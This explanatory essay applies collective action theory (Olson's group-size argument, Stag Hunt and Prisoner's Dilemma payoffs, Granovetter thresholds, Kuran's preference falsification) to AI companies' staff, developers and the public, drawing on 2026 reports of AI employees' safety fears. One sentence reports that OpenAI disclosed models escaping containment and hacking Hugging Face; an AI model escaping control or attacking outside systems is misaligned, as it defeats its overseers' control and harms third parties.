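# Collective action problems and the weakness of large groups in AI development

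## What is a collective action problem, and who faces one in AI development?

A collective action problem arises when the members of a group would all gain from acting together, but each has reason not to act, or not to act first. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why fishing fleets overfish the waters they depend on, and why most people who favour a cause never join it. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a great many people have a stake in how companies develop it, while a few executives and politicians make the decisions. One explanation for such imbalances, which the economist Mancur Olson put forward in 1965, is that large groups find it harder to act together than small, organised ones.

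The staff of AI companies are a recent case. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly resigned and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This was not new to his colleagues, one of whom wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), first published by The New York Times, reports this and draws on interviews with a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. They described encrypted chats and private dinners about the risks of AI. Nine of them recalled that staff from several companies gathered after OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many at those gatherings agreed that the industry was building AI too fast.

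No single researcher or company could slow AI development alone. If a researcher resigns, the company can hire another. A company that pauses may lose ground to its rivals, including Chinese start-ups with competitive models. Two people told reporters that the American companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

By late November the worry had intensified. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest internal models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Company spokespeople said that OpenAI had adopted safety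 requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic had already delayed work on one model for security reasons. Both reports rely on anonymous people who chose to talk, so they are good evidence that the view exists inside several companies, but not of how many employees hold it.

### The basic terms

Safer AI development, if people can achieve it, is a public good, meaning a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of drivers who each pay a bit extra for a cleaner car, so that all of them breathe better air. A driver who keeps the old car and breathes the better air anyway is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it.

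Garrett Cullity, who wrote the encyclopedia's current entry on the free rider problem, distinguishes cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must hold back. AI development involves both, since a staff campaign requires time, money and some courage from its organizers, and a slowdown requires companies to refrain from something profitable.

A selective incentive is a reward given only to those who contribute, or a penalty imposed only on those who don't. For example, a trade union might offer legal help only to its members. People sometimes provide public goods without anyone forcing them to, and Cullity counts explaining how they do so among the main tasks of research on free riding. The encyclopedia article *Free Riders* therefore goes too far in treating selective incentives as necessary for a group to get its public good.

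In an assurance problem, people are willing to act if enough others do, but cannot be sure that enough others will. For example, a tenant might gladly join a rent strike but refuse to be the only one in the building who stops paying.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each student in a class has separately heard that the instructor will be late, but none can tell what the others know until someone announces it to the room. AI staff can likewise agree privately without knowing that others agree, which is partly why John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies.

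### Letting others pay, and waiting for company

Someone who stays silent at work may be hoping that colleagues will take the risk instead, or they may be ready to take it if others join them. The two cases look identical from outside but call for different remedies.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the arithmetic for two AI companies, and it works just as well for two employees who are each wondering whether to object in public. Let *a* be what an employee gets if both speak, *b* if she speaks alone, *c* if she keeps quiet while her colleague speaks, and *d* if neither speaks. Let *p* be the probability she gives to her colleague speaking. Then it is rational for her to speak when

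*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on *c*.

| Her payoff | Colleague speaks | Colleague keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| She speaks | 4 | 0 |
| She keeps quiet, and would rather let others pay | 5 | 2 |
| She keeps quiet, but would prefer to act in company | 3 | 2 |

Whether *c* is 5 or 3, both employees do better if both speak (4) than if neither does (2). When *c* is 5, speaking is worth 4*p* to an employee and silence is worth 3*p* + 2, which is larger for every probability *p*. She therefore stays quiet even if she is certain that her colleague will speak. When *c* is 3, silence is worth only *p* + 2, so she speaks if she thinks the chance that her colleague will speak is greater than two in three.

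Game theorists call the version with the 5 a Prisoner's Dilemma and the version with the 3 a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Reassurance can solve the Stag Hunt, but solving the Prisoner's Dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs, for instance with a selective incentive. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but not vice versa. They add that when the same people interact repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation reduces the gain from free riding, so a Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt.

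The definition of a collective action problem should cover both free-rider problems and assurance problems. Under an older definition, from the political theorist Jon Elster, each person must do better by abstaining whatever the others do, which excludes assurance problems. Askell and colleagues require only that each person do better by abstaining given what they expect the others to do. Their definition suits the AI case better, because there is some reason to think that part of the silence among AI staff was an assurance problem. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told the reporters that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. In the days after Coxon resigned, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears under their own names. If they had been free riders, his speaking out would have given them another reason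 to stay silent. But they were only a handful of people, at least two of them professional safety researchers, and the many who stayed silent may have had other motives.

### Developers, staff and the public

According to *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of the primer de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, the difficulty of a collective action problem depends on how far individual interests diverge from the group's, whether a provider can restrict the good to those who pay for it, whether use exhausts it, and whether the result depends on one actor or many. Most of these factors make protection from an AI disaster hard to secure. No one can restrict it to those who contributed, and one reckless developer might undo the caution of all the others. De Neufville and Baum find three broad types of solution in the literature (government regulation, private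 markets and self-organisation by the community concerned) and expect no single one to suffice.

In AI there are at least three such problems, each with its own group of people.

The most studied collective action problem in AI development is among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that when one company cuts safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. The companies end up in much the same order as if they had all kept up their safety work, but with more dangerous systems. The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, since latecomers can often copy cheaply and learn from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies also want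 to be early but do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

The same paper lists five things that make cooperation between developers more likely, corresponding to the five letters in the formula above: more trust that the others will cooperate, more to gain from joint restraint, less to lose if a rival cheats, less to gain from cheating, and a worse result if everybody cheats. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that relays Reuters, describes deep distrust in the autumn of 2026 between the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, but this doesn't show whether he faced an assurance problem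 or hoped that the others would slow down first.

Outsiders do not always gain when companies solve a collective action problem. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers benefit, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. A competition lawyer could see a pact to slow down AI in much the same way, whatever its purpose.

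The developers' problem matters for everyone else mainly because it provides a standing argument that restraint is futile while rivals carry on. President Trump said that a slowdown would serve China's interests, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the demands for one a way to "contain" China. (Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a different objection when he called the fears "made up". If he is right, there is no public good to provide.) In the formula, the futility argument is a claim that *a* is low. If rivals would carry on regardless, even a united staff or electorate gains little by acting. Once *a* falls to the level of *d*, acting together would not help the group, so it no longer has a collective action problem. Whether *a* is that low depends on whether restraint in one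 company or country can spread to others.

Staff face collective action problems both within and across companies. Inside a company, an employee who objects bears the harm to her career herself, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Across companies, a protest that succeeds at only one may let another company take the lead, so employees need to know that their counterparts elsewhere will also protest. Reporter.gr reports that some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026, aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments".

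The public faces the third collective action problem. Customers can punish a carmaker for bad brakes, but Askell and colleagues give reasons why this works less well for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the people at risk are often not the buyers. When a court uses a biased program to decide who stays in jail before trial, the accused bears the harm but has no purchase to cancel. Future generations cannot penalise anyone. The public's other option is politics, where any one citizen's letter or vote changes very little. Regulation could ease the problem among developers, but the public has to overcome its own collective action problem before it can press politicians to regulate.

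### Who decides, and who can withhold

A group has leverage when it can credibly impose harm or loss by withholding its work, votes, money or consent. The four main groups in AI development differ in what they can decide and what they can withhold.

| | Can decide | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | How they do their own work; whether to speak, sign or leave | Labour, expertise, the good name they lend an employer |
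| The public | How to vote, what to buy, what to protest against | Votes, custom, acceptance of new products and data centres |
| Executives | What to train, what to spend on safety, when to release | New models, investment, information about risks |
| Politicians | Laws, budgets, investigations, government contracts | Legal permission, public money, relief from antitrust rules |

Much of the power to decide has moved to company executives. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* recounts that academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. By then about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI were going to industry, up from some 20 per cent two decades earlier. The article concludes that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least reason to regulate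 it, and that those with the strongest interest in regulation have the least leverage. That conclusion does not fit researchers well, because they have a strong interest in regulation and potentially a good deal of leverage, since the companies cannot easily train models without them. Voters also have a strong interest and potentially a good deal of leverage. But both groups have that leverage only when many of their members act together, and a researcher or voter acting alone has hardly any.

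A group's size does not determine its strength. A focused organisation is a small or hierarchical body that can decide, spend and act as one. A company with fifty thousand employees qualifies because its executives can give instructions and pay those who follow them. The frontier developers are few, yet no standing body can bind them all. AI researchers are far fewer than the public, but both are large groups in the sense that they consist of many people who share an interest and have nobody who can decide and act for them.

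A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe does not carry the same weight for everyone. An executive at an AI company and a bus driver would both lose everything in a catastrophe, but the executive also stands to gain a great deal if his company gets ahead and nothing goes wrong. A researcher who owns shares in the company also stands to gain, though less.

The rebalancing claim is that a stable outcome would be more likely if large groups became better able to act together, relative to focused organisations. A stable outcome is one that has a low chance of catastrophe or seizure of power and that the parties have no strong reason to overturn. The online essay *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* makes a related argument. It starts from the premise that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it themselves, the cause will be poor collective action, poorly steered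 institutions and poor shared understanding.

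## Why do large groups contribute less than small ones?

The rebalancing claim rests on the assumption that large groups are bad at acting together. Most people who think so rely, knowingly or not, on Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson pointed out that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together, although many social scientists at the time assumed that groups pursue their interests as individuals do. Each member decides separately whether to contribute money or time, and each can free ride on the rest. Olson compared the problem to a competitive market. Every producer would like a higher price, and together they could raise it by producing less, but a producer who cuts back alone just has less to sell. He argued that a producer has no more reason to pay for a lobby that would ask the government to prop up the price than to cut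 production.

### When one member will pay for everything

Suppose that a public good is worth *V* to a group as a whole and costs *C*, and that one member gets a fraction *F* of the gain. Her own gain is *F* times *V*. She would rather pay the whole cost herself than go without the good if this is more than *C*, or in other words if

*F* > *C*/*V*.

In an invented example, a government is considering a rule that would be worth $10 to each of 100 million citizens and would cost each of four firms $100 million. A campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million, and a side that campaigns unopposed gets its way.

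| | Citizens | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 100 million | 4 |
| Stake of each member | $10 | $100 million |
| Stake of the whole group (*V*) | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Each member's share (*F*) | 0.00000001 | 0.25 |
| Cost divided by total gain (*C*/*V*) | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Would one member pay for the whole campaign? | No | Yes |

The country as a whole would be $600 million better off with the rule. But any one of the firms can spend $5 million to save $100 million, while no citizen will spend $5 million to gain $10. Five cents from each citizen would pay for the campaign, and so would $10 from each of half a million citizens. But those who gave $10 would only break even, and each of them would do better by leaving the job to somebody else. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had earlier made much the same point about tariffs, in a passage quoted in *Collective Action and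 the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001). Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, who will fight much harder for it than the thousand will fight against it.

Many public goods can be bought in varying amounts, and a member's share of the gain also affects how much it buys. A group does best to keep spending until another dollar brings its members only a dollar of total benefit. A firm that gets a quarter of the gain stops earlier, when another dollar brings the group four dollars, because it receives only one of the four. In Olson's notation, where *T* is the amount of the good, the group should stop where d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*, but a member acting alone stops where *F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Even small groups therefore tend to buy too little.

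Small groups also tend to share the burden unfairly. Once the member with the most at stake has provided as much of the shared good as she wants, the others have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He cited an estimate that in almost half of American trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the costs.

However, inequality within a group can help it get a collective good. If one of the 100 million citizens owned a business that would gain $6 million from the rule, she would pay for the campaign herself and everyone else would get the rule for free. Olson knew this and never claimed that only a group's size mattered.

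### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain even by paying for the whole good alone, as each of the four firms would. Such a group will probably get the good, although Olson admitted that each member might hold out, hoping another will pay.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice whether each of the others contributes. If the campaign cost $150 million instead of $5 million, the four firms would be an intermediate group. Two of them could split the cost and each come out $25 million ahead, but only if they first reached some agreement. Olson thought we could not predict from theory whether they would.

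In a latent group, nobody notices whether any particular member contributes. The citizens are a latent group, and Olson held that they will not act unless someone forces them to or offers them something besides the good itself.

Olson argued that a sensible citizen has no reason to contribute to a large campaign just to keep others from stopping, because they won't change their plans over one missing contribution they cannot detect. He also doubted that loyalty or conviction would persuade enough people to contribute. He pointed out that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary donations, even though states can appeal to patriotism and provide services people cannot do without. This is good evidence that conviction will not fund an army, but weaker evidence about campaigns, which need far less money and can succeed when most people give nothing.

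Olson gives three reasons why larger groups contribute less. Each member gets a smaller share of the gain. Any small set of members is less likely to gain enough to cover the whole cost between them. Organising also costs more, because there are more people to find, persuade and bargain with, and the group must meet much of this cost before it gets any of the collective good.

On AI policy, the public is a latent group. AI researchers are harder to classify. People across the industry noticed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a team of ten will notice if one member refuses to work on a project. But most people who quietly decline to sign a letter or join a campaign go unnoticed outside their own team. Researchers may be an intermediate group within a team and a latent one across the industry.

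### Why doctors had a lobby and professors didn't

Large groups do organise sometimes. Olson attributed this to selective incentives, including compulsion. Governments make citizens pay taxes, and many unions have made workers join as a condition of getting the job. Other organisations sell members services they want for themselves and use the surplus to lobby. Olson called this the by-product theory of large pressure groups, because the political power is a by-product of the services.

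One of Olson's main examples was the American Medical Association. Doctors who belonged to their local medical society could expect colleagues to testify for them if a patient sued. Non-members paid more for malpractice insurance and might find members testifying for the patient. The association also published a journal that 89 per cent of the doctors in one Michigan survey received. Doctors could want these benefits without caring about the association's politics. University professors had no lobby of comparable strength, and Olson thought the most likely reason was that separate learned societies published professors' journals and ran their conferences. Professors could get what they needed for their work without joining the American Association of University Professors.

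A weakness of the by-product theory is that competition tends to reduce the profits that pay for lobbying. Econlib, an online economics library, describes this money as coming from above-normal profits on whatever the organisation sells. A rival that sold the same insurance and didn't lobby could charge less and take the members. So the theory works best where an organisation has something that rivals cannot easily copy, as the medical societies did when they controlled most of the expert witnesses.

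According to Olson, businesses depend less on such devices because most industries contain only a few firms. An index of organisations that filed lobbying reports in the United States between 1946 and 1949 had 1,247 entries, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Among 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These counts of organised groups fit the theory, but they don't show which groups got what they wanted. Olson did not think that business as a whole had outsized power on broad national questions, because the business community is also a large group and has the usual trouble organising.

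### Does a bigger group end up with less?

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", but his reasoning doesn't support a claim that strong. Hardly anyone disputes that each member will usually give less as a group grows. The group may also fall further short of the amount that would be best for it. But neither means that the group ends up with less of the good, because more people are giving. If ten people give $10 each and a thousand give $1 each, the thousand raise ten times as much.

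Whether a larger group produces more or less in total depends partly on the good. The political scientist John Chamberlin made this objection in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974). Esteban and Ray summarise the view that has since become common, which is that a larger group produces more in total when the good does not shrink as more people share it, and less when members have to divide it up. For example, if farmers win a fixed subsidy, every extra farmer leaves less for the rest. But a lighthouse is just as useful to each ship when more ships pass. If a new shipowner starts paying towards it, the others may cut what they give, but usually by less than the newcomer adds, so the total rises.

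The subsidy and the lighthouse are both public goods, since each reaches the whole group. Olson recognized the difference between them, noting that lobbies welcome new members while firms in a market want their competitors to leave. Safety from an AI disaster is like the lighthouse, because one person's safety takes nothing away from another's. By Chamberlin's reasoning, then, the number of people with an interest in safe AI should not in itself put them at a disadvantage.

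Esteban and Ray went further and argued that larger groups can do better even when members have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning depends on the combined effort of its members. A member who puts in effort *a* ends up with *w* − *v*(*a*), where *w* is her benefit if her group gets its way and *v*(*a*) is what the effort costs her. The result turns on how fast each extra unit of effort becomes more costly as she gives more. They measure this by the elasticity

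α = *a* × *v*″(*a*) / *v*′(*a*).

When α is 1, a member who has given twice as many hours finds the next hour twice as costly.

In a rough version of the argument, a group doubles in size and its members split a fixed prize, so each has half as much at stake. Each member works until the burden of another hour would outweigh its benefit to her. If α is 1, she halves her hours, and the group's total stays the same. If α is greater than 1, she cuts her hours by less than half, and the total rises. Esteban and Ray also account for how rival groups react, and they find the same threshold. When α is at least 1, a larger group is at least as likely to win, however private the prize is. When α is below 1, a larger group is still more likely to win if enough of the prize is public, and the public share required falls towards zero as α approaches 1.

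The cost of contributing probably rises steeply when people give time, since there are only 24 hours in a day, and when people are too poor to borrow. It probably rises less steeply for rich groups that give money. This would explain why fights over welfare tend to involve large groups, while fights over tariffs and tax cuts tend to involve small, narrow lobbies.

However, the model seems too optimistic when applied to the citizens and the four firms. Esteban and Ray assume that the first bit of effort takes a member almost no trouble, so everyone gives at least a little, and a little from each of 100 million citizens is plenty. But a real citizen must first hear about the rule, find out who is campaigning for it and send the money. That is too much trouble when she has only $10 at stake and her own gift will hardly change the outcome. A latent group can therefore contribute nothing, even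 when its size would be an advantage once its members started giving.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell criticised the size claim for a different reason. Olson reasoned mostly about the typical member of a large group, but many causes depend on a few people who give a great deal. Oliver and Marwell call these people a critical mass, and a larger population is more likely to contain one. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 cares enough about the rule to give $500. A town of 10,000 people has one such person, who cannot do much alone, but a country of 100 million has 10,000, who together can pay for the $5 million campaign.

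The arithmetic works only because the campaign costs the same however many people benefit from it. If the cost grew in proportion to the population, the extra enthusiasts wouldn't help. The argument also requires that people who give $500 have far more at stake than the average citizen, or care about more than their own share. And they still have to find one another, which is harder in a country than in a town. I still think this argument is the most damaging of the three to Olson's claim, because it fits what usually happens in campaigns, where a few devoted people do most of the work and the rest of those who benefit do little or nothing.

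### Groups of a hundred in the laboratory

Economists can change the size of a group in a laboratory while keeping other things the same. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments in which 1,908 students played in groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100.

In each round, a student had 50 tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned her one cent, while a token in the group account earned every member of the group, including her, 0.75, 0.30 or 0.03 cents, depending on the experiment. A selfish student would put nothing in the group account, since each token earned her more in the private account, but the group as a whole earned most if everybody put in everything.

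Most of the experiments had ten rounds spread over several weeks and rewarded students with up to three points of course credit. If a student missed a round, the software recorded her as giving nothing.

When each token returned 0.30 of a cent to every member, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what one might expect on Olson's view. When it returned 0.75 of a cent, group size made no discernible difference. In groups of 100, students still put roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their tokens into the group account in the later rounds. Course credit probably doesn't explain these contributions, because three experiments that paid cash to groups of 40 produced even higher ones.

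One possible explanation is that larger groups had more to gain. With four members and a return of 0.30, a student would earn only 10 cents more per round if everyone cooperated fully than if nobody did. With a hundred members, she would earn $14.50 more. When Isaac and colleagues lowered the return to 0.03 for groups of 40, the gain from full cooperation was again 10 cents, and contributions dropped sharply over the ten rounds. But the size of the gain cannot fully explain the results, since raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 in the large groups greatly increased the gain without increasing contributions.

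Contributions also tended to fall over time. In two experiments with 40 rounds and groups of ten, the average contribution fell from 57.5 per cent of tokens at the start to 6.8 per cent at the end. In another with 60 rounds, it fell more slowly, from 51 to 19.2 per cent. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people give partly to encourage others to give later, and so give less as the end approaches.

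In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (2018), Joachim Weimann and colleagues ran experiments with groups of up to 100 people. They found that large groups could provide a public good much as small groups did, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference.

These experiments are good evidence that being in a large group does not by itself make people selfish, but much weaker evidence about national politics. In the invented example, a dollar spent on the citizens' campaign buys $200 of benefit for the public on average, but the person who gave it gets back only $0.000002. The lowest return that Isaac and colleagues tried, three cents on the dollar, is 15,000 times as large. The experimenters also assembled the groups, explained what everyone stood to gain, set up the account and reported the total after every round. A real latent group would have to pay for all of that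 organising itself.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied people who had to do their own organising. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. What one user takes from such a resource is no longer there for the others, so on Chamberlin's reasoning these should be hard cases for large groups. The communities Ostrom studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and some had looked after their resource for centuries without selling it off or handing it to the state. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to meet eight conditions:

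1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in keeping with what they may take.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
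6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small units run the local parts and larger bodies handle what they have in common.

Several of these conditions remove what makes a group latent in Olson's sense. Monitoring makes contributions noticeable, penalties are selective incentives, and dividing a large system into small units lets neighbours see what each person does. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, a rule his neighbours could check by counting cows.

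Enforcing the rules is itself a public good, so somebody needs a reason to do it. In some irrigation systems, the farmer waiting for the next turn can see whether the farmer before him takes too much water. He watches to protect his own share, and this helps protect everyone else's.

Ostrom drew her eight conditions from case studies, which do not prove that a group that adopts them all will succeed. The resource users she studied also lived close together, depended on the resource for their living and expected to deal with each other for years. The staff of an AI company are a little like these users, but the public is not, and most people cannot easily check whether a frontier developer is keeping a safety promise.

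Small groups do not always do better than larger ones. *Group Size and Collective Action*, by Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal, compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that organised the guarding of their community forests. Medium-sized villages did much better than either small or large ones. One plausible reason is that a guard costs a small village about as much as a larger one, but fewer households share the wage. The sample is small, but there is also a theoretical case for a group-size effect that changes direction as groups grow. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) derives one from a model in which members meet repeatedly and are sometimes unable to contribute.

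There is therefore no general law that bigger groups do worse, and there may never be a single theory of when they do. Oliver (1993) concluded in a review of the field, *Formal Models of Collective Action*, that no one formal model could capture every kind of collective action. Size matters where it leaves members with small shares, makes their contributions hard to see and makes them harder to organise. These handicaps often occur together, which is why Olson's claim often looks right, but they don't have to. The public has all three. AI researchers also have small shares in the safety of the world, but they work in a few companies, talk to each other constantly and can see which colleagues have signed a public letter.

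## Why do people who agree with each other still fail to act?

A campaign can fail even without free riders if every member would happily do her share but doubts that the others will.

### Two employees, two equilibria

The simplest model of this problem is the assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt. Suppose Ana and Ben work at an AI company and both privately think it should delay a release. If both object, their manager will agree to the delay. If only one objects, the manager will make a small concession and hold the objection against that person. Each cell of the table lists Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

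| | Ben objects | Ben keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Ana objects | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ana keeps quiet | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an equilibrium, neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which each person makes a definite choice. If both object, either of them would drop from 4 to 3 by keeping quiet. If both keep quiet, either would drop from 2 to 0 by objecting. Ana and Ben both prefer the first equilibrium, but they can still get stuck in the second.

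People often stay silent because it is safer. Ana gets at least 2 by keeping quiet, whatever Ben does, and may get nothing if she objects. Her payoffs are those of the earlier Stag Hunt, so objecting is better for her only if she thinks the chance that Ben will object is greater than two in three. If she has no idea and assumes even odds, objecting is worth 2 on average and silence is worth 2.5. Game theorists therefore call mutual silence the risk-dominant equilibrium.

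Larger groups can make this worse. Suppose the delay requires all ten members of a team to object, and Ana thinks each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine will object is only 63 per cent. That is below the two in three she needs, so she keeps quiet despite her confidence in each colleague.

The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game of this kind in 1990. Each student picked a number from 1 to 7, and her earnings depended on that number and the lowest number picked in her group. If everybody picked 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everybody picked 1, each earned 70 cents. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number soon fell to 1 and stayed there, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Large groups had little trouble in the public goods experiments of Isaac and colleagues,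 where every token helped, but they do much worse when one laggard can spoil the result for everyone.

### One threshold in a hundred

Most campaigns do not need everybody, so people can wait to see who joins first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) described each person by a threshold, the share of the group she would have to see join before she did. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot. A few people, whom he called instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot even if no one else does.

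In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with a threshold of 2 sees two, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the instigator, because the two people with a threshold of 2 would see only one rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would shrink from 100 people to one. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone vandal.

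Smoother distributions of thresholds can produce the same result as this neat list. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four people in 100 will act when the standard deviation is 12, and almost everyone will when it is 13.

Groups with similar opinions can produce opposite outcomes, so an observer who sees only the outcome can easily misjudge the opinions. A person's threshold, meaning how many others must act before they will, also depends on more than their opinion. Two researchers may be equally worried about AI, but one has savings and the other needs her employer to sponsor her visa. An organiser who wants to start a cascade might do better to pay the legal costs of a few people with low thresholds than to make everybody slightly more worried.

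The example assumes that everyone in the square can see everyone else. In a company or a country, people mostly see their friends and colleagues, and what they see may mislead them.

### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It includes keeping quiet and saying the opposite of what one thinks, as when an employee who is frightened of AI joins in a joke about doomsayers. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that a person who speaks on a public question weighs her influence on the result, her reputation and the discomfort of lying. In a large group, her influence is close to zero, so she is left to choose between protecting her reputation and avoiding the discomfort of lying, and many people protect their reputation.

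Each time someone hides her fear of AI behind a joke, her colleagues take the joke at face value, conclude that such fear is rare, and hide their own. Connor Leahy's remark that AI staff had kept quiet to avoid seeming too alarmist fits this pattern.

Psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a similar pattern in surveys of Princeton undergraduates, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. In a smaller survey of 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with their peers were less likely to act on their views and more likely to feel alienated from the university. This is only a correlation, and students who feel alienated for other reasons may assume that nobody shares their views.

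Kuran's best-known case is the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He argued that many people had hidden their opposition, so neither governments nor citizens knew how close a cascade was. He cited a poll taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. This fits his theory, but they could also have been surprised if most people had changed their minds that autumn.

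A more general problem with this kind of evidence is that scholars usually study such movements after they have become large and successful, as Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games*. This leaves out the movements that failed, and researchers must rely on what people remember believing. Once a government has fallen, its former supporters also have a reason to claim they always opposed it.

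### Why private messages may not be enough

When people misjudge each other, talking in private may not be enough to get them to act, even if everyone is honest. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed this in 2000 with an example of four people, each of whom will act only if at least two of the others do. Each person knows who is friends with whom, but knows only her own friends' views.

Suppose first that the friendships form a square: Ana is friends with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, and Dev with Ana. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which would be enough. But she doesn't know whether Carla is willing. If Carla were unwilling, Ben would know of only one willing person besides himself, since he is not friends with Dev, and he would stay home. Ana therefore can't count on Ben, so she stays home too. The others reason the same way, so nobody acts, although all four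 are willing and each knows that enough people are.

If Ana is friends with Carla instead of Dev, then Ana, Ben and Carla each know that all three are willing, and each knows that the other two know it. All three act. Dev, who knows only that Carla is willing, stays home. Both cases have four friendships, but three people have common knowledge of one another's willingness only in the second.

In his book *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe used this idea to explain why people hold public ceremonies. Someone who hears a speech in a crowded square learns what the speaker thinks and sees everyone else learning it too. She would not see this if the speaker visited each listener at home. Chwe found some support in television advertising. Companies selling things people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and to pay more per viewer.

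An encrypted group chat creates common knowledge among its members, who can see who else is in it, but not among the rest of the company. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic mattered even though it told his colleagues nothing new about the risks, perhaps because every employee then knew that every other employee had read the same letter.

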